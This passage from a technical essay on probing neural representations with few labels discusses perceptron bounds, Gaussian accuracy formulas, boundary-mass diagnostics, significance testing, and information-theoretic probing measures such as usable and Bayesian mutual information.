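The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, learns a weight vector *w* from a stream of examples, each with a label *y* of +1 or −1.

1. Start with all the weights at zero.
2. For the next vector *x*, predict +1 if *w*·*x* is positive and −1 otherwise.
3. Look at the true label *y*. If the prediction was wrong, add *yx* to *w*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the stream.

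Suppose no vector is longer than *R*, and some unit vector *u* separates the classes with a positive margin γ, meaning that *y*(*u*·*x*) is at least γ for every example. Then the perceptron makes at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes, however long the stream is.

The proof finds a lower and an upper bound on the length of *w* after *M* mistakes. Each mistake adds at least γ to *w*·*u*, so the length is at least *M*γ. When a prediction is wrong, *yx* points at right angles to *w* or partly against it, so adding *yx* increases the squared length of *w* by at most *R*². The length is therefore at most *R*√*M*. Combining the two bounds gives *M*γ ≤ *R*√*M*, so *M* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

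With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 25 mistakes. The limit is the same whether the vectors have 40 numbers or 4,096, because *d* doesn't appear in the formula. The perceptron predicts each label before seeing it, as Alice and Bob's probes do in the online code, so this is much like a limit on code length, but counted in mistakes instead of bits.

The bound is less helpful when there are very few labels. Twenty-five mistakes are an error rate of 2.5% over the first 1,000 labels, but 50% over the first 50, which is no better than guessing. With a margin of 0.2, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about a probe trained on 50 labels, although the probe may well do much better than guessing.

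The margin also distinguishes real labels from arbitrary ones, which training accuracy can't do in high dimensions. Suppose the labels come from coin tosses. If *n* vectors have length at most *R* and random signs, their sum typically has length at most *R*√*n*, because they partly cancel. The margin can't exceed that length divided by *n*, so it is typically at most *R*/√*n*. With *R* = 1, that is 0.1 for 100 labels and 0.01 for 10,000. A margin that stays at 0.2 as the number of labels grows is evidence that the labels follow a pattern in the representations.

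Real data seldom have a clean margin. One mislabelled example, or one sentence that the language model represents oddly, can destroy it. The bound also depends on where the experimenter puts the origin. If all the vectors share a large component, *R* is large compared with γ, and the bound is useless unless the experimenter first subtracts the average vector.

### Two overlapping classes

In a second example, the two classes overlap and are equally common. Vectors of one class are scattered around a point μ and those of the other around −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each of *d* directions. The ratio *s* = ‖μ‖/σ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint, in units of σ. Someone who knew μ would assign a new vector to the class with the nearer centre, and would be right with probability Φ(*s*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.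 For *s* = 2, that is 97.7%.

The experimenter doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from *n* labelled vectors. The simplest way is to multiply each vector by its label and take the average:

*w* = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*

The average consists of μ plus an error. Averaging reduces the noise in each direction to σ/√*n*, but there are *d* directions, so the squared length of the error is about *d*σ²/*n*. The probe then classifies a new vector by the sign of *w*·*x*. Its chance of being right is Φ of *w*·μ divided by σ‖*w*‖. Here *w*·μ is about ‖μ‖², and ‖*w*‖² is about ‖μ‖² + *d*σ²/*n*. Dividing through by σ gives

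accuracy ≈ Φ( *s* / √(1 + *d*/(*ns*²)) )

The next table uses this formula with *s* = 2.

| Training labels | Accuracy with *d* = 40 (%) | Accuracy with *d* = 4,096 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.2 | 59.8 |
| 64 | 96.9 | 68.6 |
| 256 | 97.5 | 81.4 |
| 1,024 | 97.7 | 92.1 |
| 4,096 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| No limit | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Both columns end at the same accuracy, but with 16 labels they are more than 34 points apart. The difference comes from the 4,056 extra directions, which contain only noise. Each adds a small random error to *w*, and together these errors far outweigh μ. The probe in 4,096 dimensions would still classify its own 16 training vectors correctly, because each is part of the average.

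"Strong regularity" therefore covers two different quantities. The separation *s* determines the probe's maximum accuracy, and *d*/*s*² sets the scale for the number of labels needed to reach it. For *s* = 2 and *d* = 4,096, that scale is 1,024 labels. Separation matters a great deal when labels are scarce. With 16 labels in 4,096 dimensions, doubling *s* to 4 raises accuracy from 60% to 83%, slightly higher than with 256 labels at *s* = 2.

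The probe also learns slowly in the 4,096-dimensional column, even though the vectors contain the information it needs. They give only 60% accuracy after 16 labels but can support 97.7%.

### Learning a concept from one picture

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) developed a similar theory for real representations, which do not form two tidy clouds, and tested it on images. They used ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of objects, and chose 1,000 other kinds it had not been trained on, such as the coati and the numbat. For each pair of new concepts, they averaged the network's vectors for a few pictures of each to get two prototypes, then assigned each test picture to the concept with the nearer prototype.

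Accuracy averaged 92.0% with one training picture per concept and 98.6% with five. The same method scored only about 50% to 65% on raw pixels or the vectors of an untrained network, so with ten labels in all, the advantage over an untrained network was more than 30 points. More elaborate classifiers did no better than prototypes with so few examples.

For *m* examples per concept, their theory predicts that a test picture of concept *a* goes to the right prototype with probability Φ(SNR). The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

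SNR = ½ · [ *S* + (*R_b*²/*R_a*² − 1)/*m* ] / √( 1/(*D_a m*) + *O_b*/*m* + *O_a* )

*S* is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by *R_a*², the squared spread of class *a*. The second term in the numerator is a bias. When the classes differ in spread, the method puts the boundary too close to the centre of the wider class, so the probe misclassifies that class's members more often. The bias shrinks as *m* grows.

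*D_a* is the effective number of directions in which class *a* varies. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* defines it as the participation ratio,

*D* = (Σ *Rᵢ*²)² / Σ *Rᵢ*⁴

where *Rᵢ* is the spread in direction *i*, and reports that it is often much smaller than the number of neurons. For example, a class might have a variance of 1 in 40 directions and 0.001 in the other 4,056. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, but *D* is only about 49. A probe on such vectors can learn about as fast as in the 40-dimensional column of the table, provided that the difference between the classes also lies in those 40 directions.

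*O_a* and *O_b* measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. *O_a* is not divided by *m*, so extra examples don't remove it. A prototype classifier can't correct for this variation because it uses only the centres. The best linear classifier can, because it also uses how each class varies. The choice between a prototype and a fully trained linear probe can therefore matter with many labels, even though it made no difference with a few.

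The formula leaves out a term that *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* includes for directions in which both classes vary. The two normal clouds have identical noise, so for them this term is as large as the one containing *D_a*. Including it gives theoretical accuracies nearly the same as those in the table above.

Sorscher and colleagues conclude that more dimensions make few-shot learning easier, while in the table they make it much harder. The results differ because the table keeps the noise in each direction constant, so extra directions add to the total noise. In the SNR formula, *S* is relative to a class's overall spread, so extra directions leave less of the same total variation in each one. Spreading the 40-dimensional example's total variance evenly over 4,096 directions would raise *s* from 2 to about 20, and accuracy with 16 labels would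 go from 94% to nearly 100%. To estimate how many labels a probe needs, the experimenter therefore has to know how the variation is distributed, because the number of entries in a vector is a poor guide.

### Counting examples near the boundary

A practical forecast of how many labels a probe needs should use something an experimenter can measure. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, propose counting the examples close to the probe's boundary, where a shortage of labels is supposed to matter most, and give a short calculation for yes-or-no properties.

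1. Train a linear probe with weights *w* and offset *b* on one set of labelled examples.
2. For each held-out vector *z*, compute its distance from the boundary, |*w*·*z* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖.
3. Find the share *B* of held-out vectors within a small distance ε.
4. Divide *B* by ε and by β, the share of the held-out vectors in the less common predicted class.

If 3% of the vectors lie within 0.1 of the boundary and the probe assigns 40% of them to the smaller class, the result is 0.03/(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.75. As ε shrinks, *B*/(εβ) approaches the quantity that Zhang and colleagues define as effective boundary complexity:

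ψ = 2 ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x* / min(*P*(yes), *P*(no))

The integral adds up the density *p* of the vectors over the whole boundary. The factor of 2 accounts for the strip's two sides. Steps 2 to 4 need no labels for the held-out vectors, which helps when labels are hard to get.

Zhang and colleagues prove that stretching the space by a factor of k at right angles to the boundary divides ψ by k, while stretching it parallel to the boundary leaves ψ unchanged. Over 74 transformations of artificial two-dimensional data, the measured values had a median error of 0.38%. They then stretched vectors from two image networks, using eight pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, and measured the label budget, which is the number of images per class that a probe needs to reach 90% of the best accuracy with full data. Stretching by a factor of two at right angles to the boundary reduced the average budget from 3.62 to 2.08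 images per class, while stretching parallel to the boundary changed it by only 0.02.

The two normal clouds explain why this works. Doubling every vector's component along μ makes the probe learn as if it had 16 times as many labels, without changing the final accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues took the direction for the stretch from a probe trained on all the data, so the stretched vectors already contained some of what the small-sample probes would otherwise have had to learn from their labels. The experiment confirms that the geometry affects how many labels a probe needs, but an experimenter with only a few labels can't use this stretch.

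Boundary mass can also fail to show the difference between the two columns of the earlier table. At the ideal boundary, it is 0.22/σ in both 40 and 4,096 dimensions, because there it depends only on how the classes overlap along μ. At the boundary of a probe trained on 16 labels, it is about 0.47/σ in 40 dimensions and 1.55/σ in 4,096. Whether boundary mass reflects the effect of noisy directions therefore depends on how many labels the first probe had.

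Boundary mass helped only slightly in choosing between networks. Zhang and colleagues compared four image networks on 40 pairs of classes from CIFAR-100. The other diagnostics together explained 73.4% of the variation in label budgets, and adding boundary mass raised this to 74.9%. On a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, the increase from 70.1% to 70.9% was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, boundary mass alone had a correlation of 0.49 with the label budget, about as strong as the correlation of −0.53 for the probe's ordinary held-out accuracy.

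Those figures come from probes trained on a full training split, and anyone with that many labels has no need to forecast a label budget. Results were more encouraging when starting from only two labels per class, where boundary mass had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of randomly chosen labels needed to reach 95% of the best accuracy. But that experiment compared versions of boundary mass only with each other. In a separate simulation with 2, 5 or 10 labels per class, adding boundary mass to the other diagnostics never reduced the average number of labels the chosen network needed.

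The measure also changes with the scale of the features. Rankings based on raw vectors had a correlation of only 0.37 with rankings based on standardised ones. Penalising boundary mass during training reduced it by 16% to 36%, but the probes were no more accurate with the same labels. All the experiments on real data used images. The calculation could be done just as easily on a language model's vectors, but its usefulness there is untested. For now, plotting the learning curve from the few labels available is probably a better way to find out whether more would help.

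### Errors from the test set

So far, accuracy has meant a probe's true accuracy over all possible examples. An experimenter only sees its accuracy on a test set. If the true accuracy is *p* and the *N* test items are independent, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 test items has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so scores from 72% to 88% would be unsurprising. The standard error falls to 1.8 points with 500 items and 0.4 with 10,000. Kantamneni and colleagues' test sets averaged 1,945 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points.

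These errors are large enough to affect the comparisons in oLMpics, whose test sets contain between 280 and 599 questions, according to *On the data requirements of probing*. The always-never task has the smallest test set, and a score of 55% on its 280 questions has a standard error of 3 points. RoBERTa-large scored one point below the word-vector baseline on that task, but a difference that small is no evidence that the baseline is better.

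The formula can also be too optimistic. A thousand tagged words may come from only 40 sentences, and if the language model represents a sentence poorly, the probe may get several of its words wrong. The test set then contains less information than a thousand independent words would. Counting errors by sentence gives a more realistic estimate.

### Comparing two representations

Most probing studies test which of two representations makes a property easier to extract, or which of two probes extracts it better. *On the data requirements of probing* calls this a comparison problem. Both sides have the same task and usually differ only in either the encoder that produces the vectors or the classifier.

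If both sides use the same test items, the experimenter can pair the results. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, do not help to decide between them. McNemar's test looks only at the rest:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the number of items that only the first probe gets right, and *b* the number that only the second gets right. Suppose that on 1,000 items, *a* is 50 and *b* is 30. The difference in accuracy is 2 points, and χ² is 400/80 = 5. This exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. With the same proportions on 100 items, *a* would be 5 and *b* would be 3, and χ² would be only 0.5.

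The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and 0.8 is a common minimum. If the true proportions are 5% and 3%, as in this example, 1,000 test items give a power of only about 0.6, and reaching 0.8 takes about 1,600. The paper estimates power by simulation, repeatedly sampling items from the test results, applying McNemar's test to each sample, and calculating the share of significant results over several random seeds.

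Its simplest experiment adds random noise to word vectors and tests whether a linear probe for verb tense can tell the noisy vectors from the originals. The comparison reached a power of 0.8 with 1,024 test items when the noise variance was 0.1, but needed up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03. Detecting small differences between representations can easily require more test items than a dataset has.

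### A bound that counts classifiers

The paper also offers a rule for choosing the size of a dataset after a pilot study. The experimenter measures the difference in accuracy between the two sides, halves it, and asks how many training labels would guarantee that each probe comes at least that close to the best probe of its kind. The guarantee comes from a textbook bound for a finite set *F* of possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in accuracy is at most

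√( 2 ln(2|*F*|/δ) / *n* )

The paper sets δ to 10⁻⁸. It notes that a linear probe on *D* numbers has *D* + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, which allows 2³² values. It then gives the number of classifiers, |*F*|, as 2³² × (*D* + 1). With this count, the bound for *D* = 4,096 and 65,536 training labels is 0.039, or about 4 percentage points.

That count is wrong. Each weight can take any of its 2³² values independently of the others, so the possibilities multiply, and |*F*| is 2^(32(*D* + 1)). With the correct count, the bound in the same example is 1.67. Accuracy can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 would take about 73 million labels instead of the 40,000 in the preprint. As with Cover's result, the problem is that the bound allows for every possible setting of the weights, and a linear probe in thousands of dimensions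 has too many for the guarantee to be useful.

For a linear probe on BERT's 768 numbers, the rule recommends about 384 divided by the squared difference in accuracy. Even without the bound behind it, this formula can be useful if it works, and the paper compares its recommendations with the simulated power. The next table shows four of the comparisons. In the swapped-words task, the probe detects whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. The damaged BERT had extra training on scrambled text. The last column gives the smallest tested training set with adequate power. The test set was always a quarter of that size.

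| Comparison | Difference in pilot studies (points) | Recommended training labels | Sufficient training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe, verb tense | 0.9 to 4.9 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear and multilayer probe, sentence length | 2.5 to 4.9 | 40,001 to 148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear and multilayer probe, swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | more than 65,536 |

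In the first three comparisons, the recommendations were always large enough, as the paper reports. But they were at least three times as large as needed, and in one case about 280 times. A rule that recommends so much data can easily pass this check. The recommendation also depends heavily on the pilot study. For BERT and GloVe, one pilot study found a difference of 4.9 points and another found 0.9. Because the rule divides by the square of the difference, the second recommendation was 29 times the first.

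For the last comparison, the paper concludes that the two probes don't differ, so a larger dataset would be pointless. This may be right, but a test that fails to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The pilot differences can't show whether the probes differ either, because they are averages of absolute values. If two equally good probes each sometimes score slightly higher than the other, the average absolute difference is still positive.

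The rule also ties the size of the test set to the size of the training set, which makes little sense for few-label probes. McNemar's test gains power as the test set grows. To find out which of two representations does better with 50 labels, the experimenter should keep the training set at 50 and enlarge only the test set. Enlarging both would compare the representations at a larger number of labels, where the ranking might differ because learning curves can cross.

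### Redrawing the training labels

A large test set measures the accuracy of one trained probe precisely, but a different sample of 50 labels would have produced a different probe. The variation in accuracy between such samples can easily be larger than the error from the test set. In the 40-dimensional example with *s* = 2, a probe trained on four labels has an accuracy of about 86%, but the accuracy would fall between 81% and 89% in only roughly two-thirds of samples.

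Real data are likely to vary more than the example, where every vector is an equally typical member of its class. A sample of real texts may contain three near-duplicates or a mislabelled text. The problem is worse for rare properties. If 5% of texts have the property, a random sample of 20 contains no positive examples 36% of the time, and a probe can't learn from such a sample. Experimenters often avoid this by fixing the number of examples per class, but the result then describes a balanced sample, which someone has to find first.

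Zhang and colleagues measured this variation for their own diagnostic. They drew five different small training sets for each combination of task and network, and each time chose the network with the lowest boundary mass. The choices agreed only 56% of the time with two labels per class and 65% with ten, so a different sample would often have led to a different choice of network.

The remedy is to draw several training sets of the same size, train a probe on each, and report the average score and its spread. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 25 draws has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of training set. More draws don't reduce the error from the test set, because all the probes share the same test items. With 100 test items and 80% accuracy, that error is about 4 points.

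Changing only the random seed doesn't show how much the results depend on which examples were drawn. A new seed changes the starting weights or the order of training, but the probe still sees the same 50 examples. For a linear probe trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights, the seed may make no difference, so the results would look stable even if a different sample would change them. When comparing two representations, the experimenter should also train both probes on the same draws, so that an unlucky sample affects both.

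Online codes have the same weakness because they depend on the order in which Alice sends the labels. *On the data requirements of probing* found that the first few probes sometimes predicted worse than the uniform code, especially when the early labels were unbalanced. Shuffling the data and recomputing the code several times would show how much of a difference in code length comes from the order.

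Redrawing requires a pool of labels much larger than each sample. A researcher with 10,000 labels can repeatedly draw 50 of them to study how well a probe works with few labels. With only 60 labels, any two samples of 50 would share at least 40 examples, so their scores would vary less than those of independent samples. The paper suggests dividing a small dataset into six parts and rotating which ones serve for training, validation and testing. This uses every label, but the training sets still overlap, so agreement among the six scores is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

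## Total information, usable information and labels needed

In 2020 researchers disagreed about what a probe should measure, and the disagreement matters for small training sets. If the aim is to find out how much information about the labels a representation contains, an experimenter should use the most powerful probe available and as many labels as possible. Limiting training to 50 labels makes that estimate worse.

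### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend that aim. They propose that a probe should estimate mutual information, the average number of bits that a vector *R* provides about a label *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

The entropy H(*T*) is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty exactly for a language model's vectors, but no probe's true average loss can be lower than it. A probe therefore gives a lower limit:

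I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − average loss of the probe

For English part-of-speech tagging with 16 tags, the entropy of the tags, H(*T*), is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors provide at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A better probe would bring this estimate closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

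The mutual information view conflicts with Hewitt and Liang's advice to choose a probe that memorises little, because under that view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. Pimentel et al. also question penalising memorisation at all, since learning a language partly consists of memorising words.

### Why no network can add information

Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. For a text *S* and any function *f*,

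I(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ I(*T*; *S*)

Computing something from a text can lose information about the label but can't add any. BERT's vectors are computed from the text, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the text does. They probably don't contain less either. If BERT never gives exactly the same vector to words in two different contexts, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the vector, so no information about grammar is lost.

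The same reasoning applies to practically any random encoder, since random weights also tend to give different sentences different vectors. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) mentions a simpler case, in which every sentence gets its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors.

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, imagine intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. With unlimited computation, the interceptor could decrypt them and read the opponent's plans, so the messages have high mutual information with the plans. If the messages are encrypted with RSA, a standard method, and the interceptor knows the public key, the encrypted and plain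 texts have the same mutual information with any label.

Suppose someone has to learn from labelled examples which messages announce an attack. A few dozen labels might be enough with the plain texts, but they would learn practically nothing from the same labels on the encrypted texts. Mutual information is the same in both cases, so it can't measure how easy a property is to learn.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a model's vectors is "nonsensical", and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction but do not define it themselves. Hewitt and colleagues agree on the mathematics but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, which is more useful for the argument from few labels.

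Ease of learning also affected the estimates. Pimentel's group compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because one could identify the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fastText vector. But in six of the eleven languages, the part-of-speech probe had a higher loss on BERT than on fastText. In Turkish, with 37,769 training words, the loss was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. The paper attributes this to the finite training sets. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since BERT had the lower loss in Marathi with only 2,997 training words.

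The dispute with Hewitt and Liang may also matter less in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) compares selectivity with the information gain measured by Pimentel's group, which is a representation's estimated information minus that of a baseline such as fastText. Zhu and Rudzicz found that the two criteria have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and largely identify the same probes as good.

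### Information that a given probe can use

Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful reader with a specified family of probes *V*, for example all linear probes. They define the remaining uncertainty H_V(*Y* | *X*) as the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve when it predicts the label *Y* from the vector *X*. Usable information is the reduction in loss that the vector makes possible:

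I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y*) is the lowest loss the family can achieve without the vector. The family must include probes that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, raises the usable information for any family of classifiers that can classify plain text but can't break the encryption. Similarly, a language model can transform text so that a linear probe can predict a label it couldn't predict from the raw input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly non-linear form can be high in total information but low in usable information. *Mecha-nudges for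 Machines* (2026) defines a version for single examples, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

Usable information still doesn't account for the number of labels, because it is defined by the best probe in the family, however many labels it takes to find that probe. The invented representations A and B from the code-length example have the same usable information if their curves level off at the final loss they share, even though B needs far more labels to reach it. Hewitt and colleagues state that usable information does not measure sample efficiency.

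Usable information is also hard to estimate reliably from few labels. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimation error is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the capacity of the probe family, and the other is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. With 50 labels and probes that give every answer a probability of at least 1%, the second term alone is about 4.6 bits at 90% confidence. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so the bound is too loose to be useful with 50 labels.

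### What a representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can also hide information that the representation adds. For example, vectors might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous, as with "run". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on these vectors would score lower than one on plain word vectors, and the difference would wrongly suggest that the new vectors added nothing.

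Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector *B* joined to the representation *R*, and the other receives *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in loss estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

They applied this conditional probing to ELMo, with linear probes and the layer 0 word vectors as the baseline. Ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit was in information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplies. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information that is absent from the word vectors remains available in much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggests. For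 named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern across layers.

These experiments used large training sets. With very few labels, the probe might do worse with the representation than without it, even if the representation contains something new, because joining two vectors would double the number of weights the probe has to learn. Hewitt and colleagues note that an experimenter can combine their method with code length, which would at least reflect the difficulty of learning the extra weights from few labels.

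### Accuracy against complexity

Another response is to avoid choosing between powerful and simple probes. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that maximising accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary engineering, and that minimising complexity alone also gives absurd results. When they restricted linear probes to small weights, the best representation for part of speech was a one-hot encoding, which records only the word's identity. However, they trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe and seem to have penalised large weights only in the probe's own matrix, so part of the one-hot encoding's advantage may come from learning that the complexity measure did not count.

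"Pareto Probing" proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises a representation in one number. One of the paper's measures of complexity is how accurately a probe can fit training examples with shuffled labels.

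On part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Looking up each word in a dictionary gives 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language, and the paper concludes that the task is too easy. It recommends full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. On dependency parsing, the area for English is 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText and 0.39 with random word vectors.

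In Marathi, however, BERT's area was 0.25 and fastText's was 0.27. The Marathi treebank has only about 3,000 training words, and this small number of labels may explain why BERT lacked its usual lead. The method can't confirm this, because it varies the complexity of the probe but not the number of labels in each dataset.

### What a learner gains after N labels

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, put the number of labels into the definition. They imagine a learner who starts with a prior distribution over probe weights and updates it with *N* labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between two losses on new examples:

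I(*R* → *T* | *N* labels) = H(*T* | *N* labels) − H(*T* | *R*, *N* labels)

The learner achieves the first loss using only the label frequencies, and the second using the vectors as well. With no labels, the difference between the two losses is zero if the prior favours no particular relation between vectors and labels. As *N* grows, the difference approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes, or the full mutual information if that family contains the true relation.

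It can be negative between these extremes. Suppose that two labels are equally common and a feature is independent of them, but the learner initially assigns a probability of two-thirds to the feature matching the label. The learner's average loss is then 1.085 bits with the feature and 1 bit without it, so the feature provides −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in a real task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words. They trained probes on 50 amounts of data, from a single example to a whole treebank. With little data, probes on BERT and similar models predicted English relations worse than predictions based only on how common each relation was. The probe on fastText did not have this problem. On part of speech, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the number of labels increased, much as Zhang and Bowman's random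 encoder caught up with their language model.

They attribute this to high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior, which let the learner overfit. Their approximation may also have contributed. A fully Bayesian learner averages over all plausible weights, but they used only the most probable ones, which tends to make predictions overconfident when labels are scarce. A practical few-label probe usually uses a single set of weights too, so it faces the same risk.

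### One curve, many measures

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* how several of these measures relate to a single learning curve. This curve, which they call the loss-data curve, plots a probe's average loss, L(*n*), against the number of labels, *n*.

- A single probe's loss is the height of the curve at one value of *n*. Accuracy is the corresponding slice when the vertical axis shows accuracy instead of loss.
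- Mutual information depends on the height that the curve approaches with unlimited labels, provided that the probe can fit any relation.
- The online code length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

Usable information can be described with the same curves, using the height that the curve for a restricted family of probes approaches as the number of labels grows. Bayesian mutual information is the vertical distance at *n* labels between the curves of a learner without the vectors and a learner with them.

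The curves of probe loss against dataset size can cross for two representations. One representation may then have better accuracy and code length on a small dataset, and the other on a large one. Mutual information reflects only the limit of infinite data.

### A noisy copy of the label and the raw bits

Whitney and colleagues construct an example where the curves cross sharply. Each input is a string of *d* random bits, and a fixed secret subset of the positions determines the label. The label is 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter compares two representations of the input:

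- **The noisy copy** is a single bit that equals the label, except that it is wrong with probability α.
- **The raw bits** are the input itself.

A learner given the noisy copy can repeat the bit and be right with probability 1 − α. More labels don't raise this accuracy, because the errors are random.

The raw bits determine the label completely, but the learner has to find the secret positions. Each labelled string gives one equation, in which only whether the sum of bits is odd or even matters. For example, suppose the three-bit strings 110, 011 and 111 have labels 0, 1 and 0. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the third bit and have the same label, so the third position isn't secret. The second position must then be secret because 011 has label 1, and the first must be too because 110 has label 0. In general, *d* independent equations determine the whole subset, and Gaussian elimination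 solves them.

For *d* = 100 and α = 0.1, the losses and online code lengths are as follows, ignoring the few bits a learner needs to find out how reliable the noisy copy is.

| Labels so far | Loss on the next label, noisy copy (bits) | Loss on the next label, raw bits (bits) | Code so far, noisy copy (bits) | Code so far, raw bits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 23 | 50 |
| 110 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 52 | 100 |
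| 213 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 469 | 100 |

The raw bits give a lower loss from about 100 labels on, but their total code becomes shorter only after about 213, because it still includes the code for the 100 labels that the learner had to guess. Between 100 and 213 labels, the two measures therefore rank the representations differently on the same dataset.

The reversal near *d* labels also depends on the learner. It assumes Gaussian elimination, which suits this rule but is not how people train probes. If the secret subset has at least two positions, no single bit is correlated with the label, so a linear probe on the raw bits can never do better than guessing. The raw bits therefore contain no usable information for linear probes, and the noisy copy is better for any number of labels. A multilayer probe would probably need many more than 100 examples to learn the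 rule from the raw bits.

### Fixing the loss instead of the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues propose to choose a target loss ε first and then measure what it costs to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that is enough:

εSC = min { *n* : L(*n*) ≤ ε }

Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(*n*) − ε)

On the graph, ε sample complexity is the number of labels at which the curve first reaches a horizontal line at height ε, and surplus description length is the area between the curve and that line. If two representations reach ε after the same number of labels, the one whose probes predicted better along the way has the smaller surplus. Once there are enough labels to reach ε, adding more doesn't change either measure, assuming the loss keeps falling.

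In the parity example with ε = 0.1 bits, the raw bits need 103 labels and have a surplus of about 90 bits. The noisy copy never reaches the target, so its label count and surplus are both infinite.

Whitney and colleagues also define a version without a chosen target, which subtracts the lowest loss possible given the input. They describe it as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it grows forever for a learner with continuous weights, because more data keeps determining the weights more precisely. The standard formula for code length also implies unlimited growth, because its term (*k*/2) log₂ *n* adds *k*/2 bits each time the number of labels doubles, or about 512 bits for a linear yes-or-no probe on 1,024 numbers. The raw bits in the parity example are an exception, because there are finitely many secret subsets and identifying the right one takes 100 bits. The objection doesn't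 apply to a target that the probe can get below, because the sum stops growing once it does.

### Digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits from MNIST. One came from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and another was the 784 raw pixels. The third had eight numbers per image and came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives losses and code lengths in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

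| Measure | Object network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss after 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Code length for 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Code length for 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
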